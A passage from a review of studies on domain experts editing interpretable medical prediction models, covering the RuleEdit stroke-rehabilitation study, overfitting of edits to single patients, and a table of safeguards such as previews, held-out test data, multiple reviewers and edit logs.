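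CoExplain's trees predicted better than hand-edited ones on both datasets, although they were further from the guideline. So closer agreement with a guideline doesn't guarantee better predictions, even on the data the guideline came from. A person's general idea may be right even when the exact cut-offs are wrong. Many participants found cut-offs difficult, and some welcomed help with unfamiliar medical values such as maximum heart rate.

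In an earlier study, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning to more accurate guideline rules. This preference is understandable in someone who has to explain a decision, but risky when the person knows little about the subject. The participants weren't experts, so the study can't show how much a cardiologist's edits would reduce accuracy.

### Edits that help one patient

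*RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) had 21 participants. Nine were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation, and the other 12 were students and health workers with little or no such experience. A neural network rated videos of people bringing a cup to the mouth on how far the arm moved and whether the person compensated, for example by leaning forward.

To correct the network, participants chose simple rules about a movement and adjusted their cut-offs. The system left the network's weights unchanged and averaged the rules' predictions with the network's. If the network gives a label a probability of 70% and three rules each give it 20%, the average is (70 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4, or 32.5%, and the system will often choose a different label. The fault stays in the network, so removing the rules restores the original predictions.

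Before accepting an edit, participants saw a preview of its expected effect on performance. In one condition they also saw a picture of how the network's grouping of similar patients would shift. The researchers tested each edit on the patient the participant wrote it for and then on other patients.

| Change in performance, in points | Performance preview | Performance and picture |
|---|---|---|
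| Same patient, all participants | +11.5 | +36.4 |
| Same patient, therapists only | +11.2 | +33.9 |
| Across patients, all participants | +2.4 | −5.1 |
| Across patients, therapists only | +5.6 | −3.0 |

The fuller preview more than tripled the benefit for the current patient but made the edits worse for other patients. Participants seem to have overfitted their edits to the patient in front of them. The gains for single patients may also be larger than usual because participants worked on cases where the network was wrong or they disagreed with it, which left plenty of room for improvement.

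With the simpler preview, the therapists' edits improved results across patients by 5.6 points, while the other participants' edits made no difference on average. This is some evidence that expertise helps people find rules that carry over, though it comes from only nine therapists.

Lee and Teo compared the rules with "direct retraining", in which they fine-tuned the network on cases that participants had relabelled, pooling the corrections from all patients. At best, this improved the ratings of arm movement by about 2 points but worsened those of compensation by about 15, an average loss of 6.5. So changing the weights did not solve the problem of carrying corrections over to other patients.

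Mistaken labels could explain some of that loss. Before they saw the network's output, participants judged only about 68% of the videos correctly, and even the therapists were right on only about 72%. Like the birdwatcher in the earlier example, they may have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

### Safeguards with and without evidence

The studies tested some protections against bad edits and merely used or recommended others.

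| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Preview of an edit's effects | Tested by Lee and Teo; the fuller preview helped one patient and harmed others |
| Automatic improvement of a person's rules | Tested by Chen, Bai and colleagues; more accurate than editing by hand |
| Test data from another period or hospital | Tested by Gennatas and colleagues and by Digitale and colleagues; revealed benefits that same-source data hid |
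| Test data that the editor never sees | Used by Wu and colleagues; showed that edits did not improve the models on average |
| Several reviewers | Used in the hospital studies, but not compared with a single reviewer |
| Edit log and undo | Built into GAM Changer; no test of whether they prevent errors |

A preview needs to include cases other than the one the editor is trying to fix. Lee and Teo's system could show the expected effect on one patient or on all of them, but participants still accepted edits that made other patients' results worse. A stricter system could apply a rule to other patients only after the rule had passed a test on them. Someone would have to choose that test carefully, because a test on faulty records could block a good edit.

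Additional reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three share a misconception, the majority is wrong as often as each of them. In the Boston study, averaging the ratings of 15 clinicians didn't remove their tendency to underestimate the danger of high blood urea nitrogen. Dividing by the spread of the ratings even gives more weight to a mistake that everyone makes.

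It also matters when reviewers give their opinions. The clinicians in the Boston study rated each group before learning its death rate, so the records couldn't influence them. Hegselmann's team discussed each curve while looking at it, and caught themselves making up explanations. Asking reviewers to sketch the curve they expect before showing them the learned one seems sensible, but neither study compared the two procedures.

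An edit log makes a bad edit easier to find and reverse. According to Wang and colleagues, one data scientist said a log would help their company's auditors. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, despite GAM Changer's safeguards, users could still overfit the model, introduce a harmful bias or deliberately manipulate its predictions. A log also includes only the reasons that people choose to write down.

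A language model could propose edits or act as another reviewer, but none of these studies tried that. It could search medical research for an explanation of an odd curve faster than a physician. But it might also produce a convincing explanation for a wrong curve, as people already do, which would make it a poor safeguard against that mistake.

Researchers could test the remaining safeguards with the method Kaur and colleagues used. They could plant faults in a dataset, leave in some patterns that are surprising but true, and ask physicians to edit the model. Some physicians would work alone, and others would have a second reviewer or a language model. The researchers should count both the faults each group corrected and the true patterns it removed, because counting only corrected faults would give a perfect score to an editor who flattens every odd curve.
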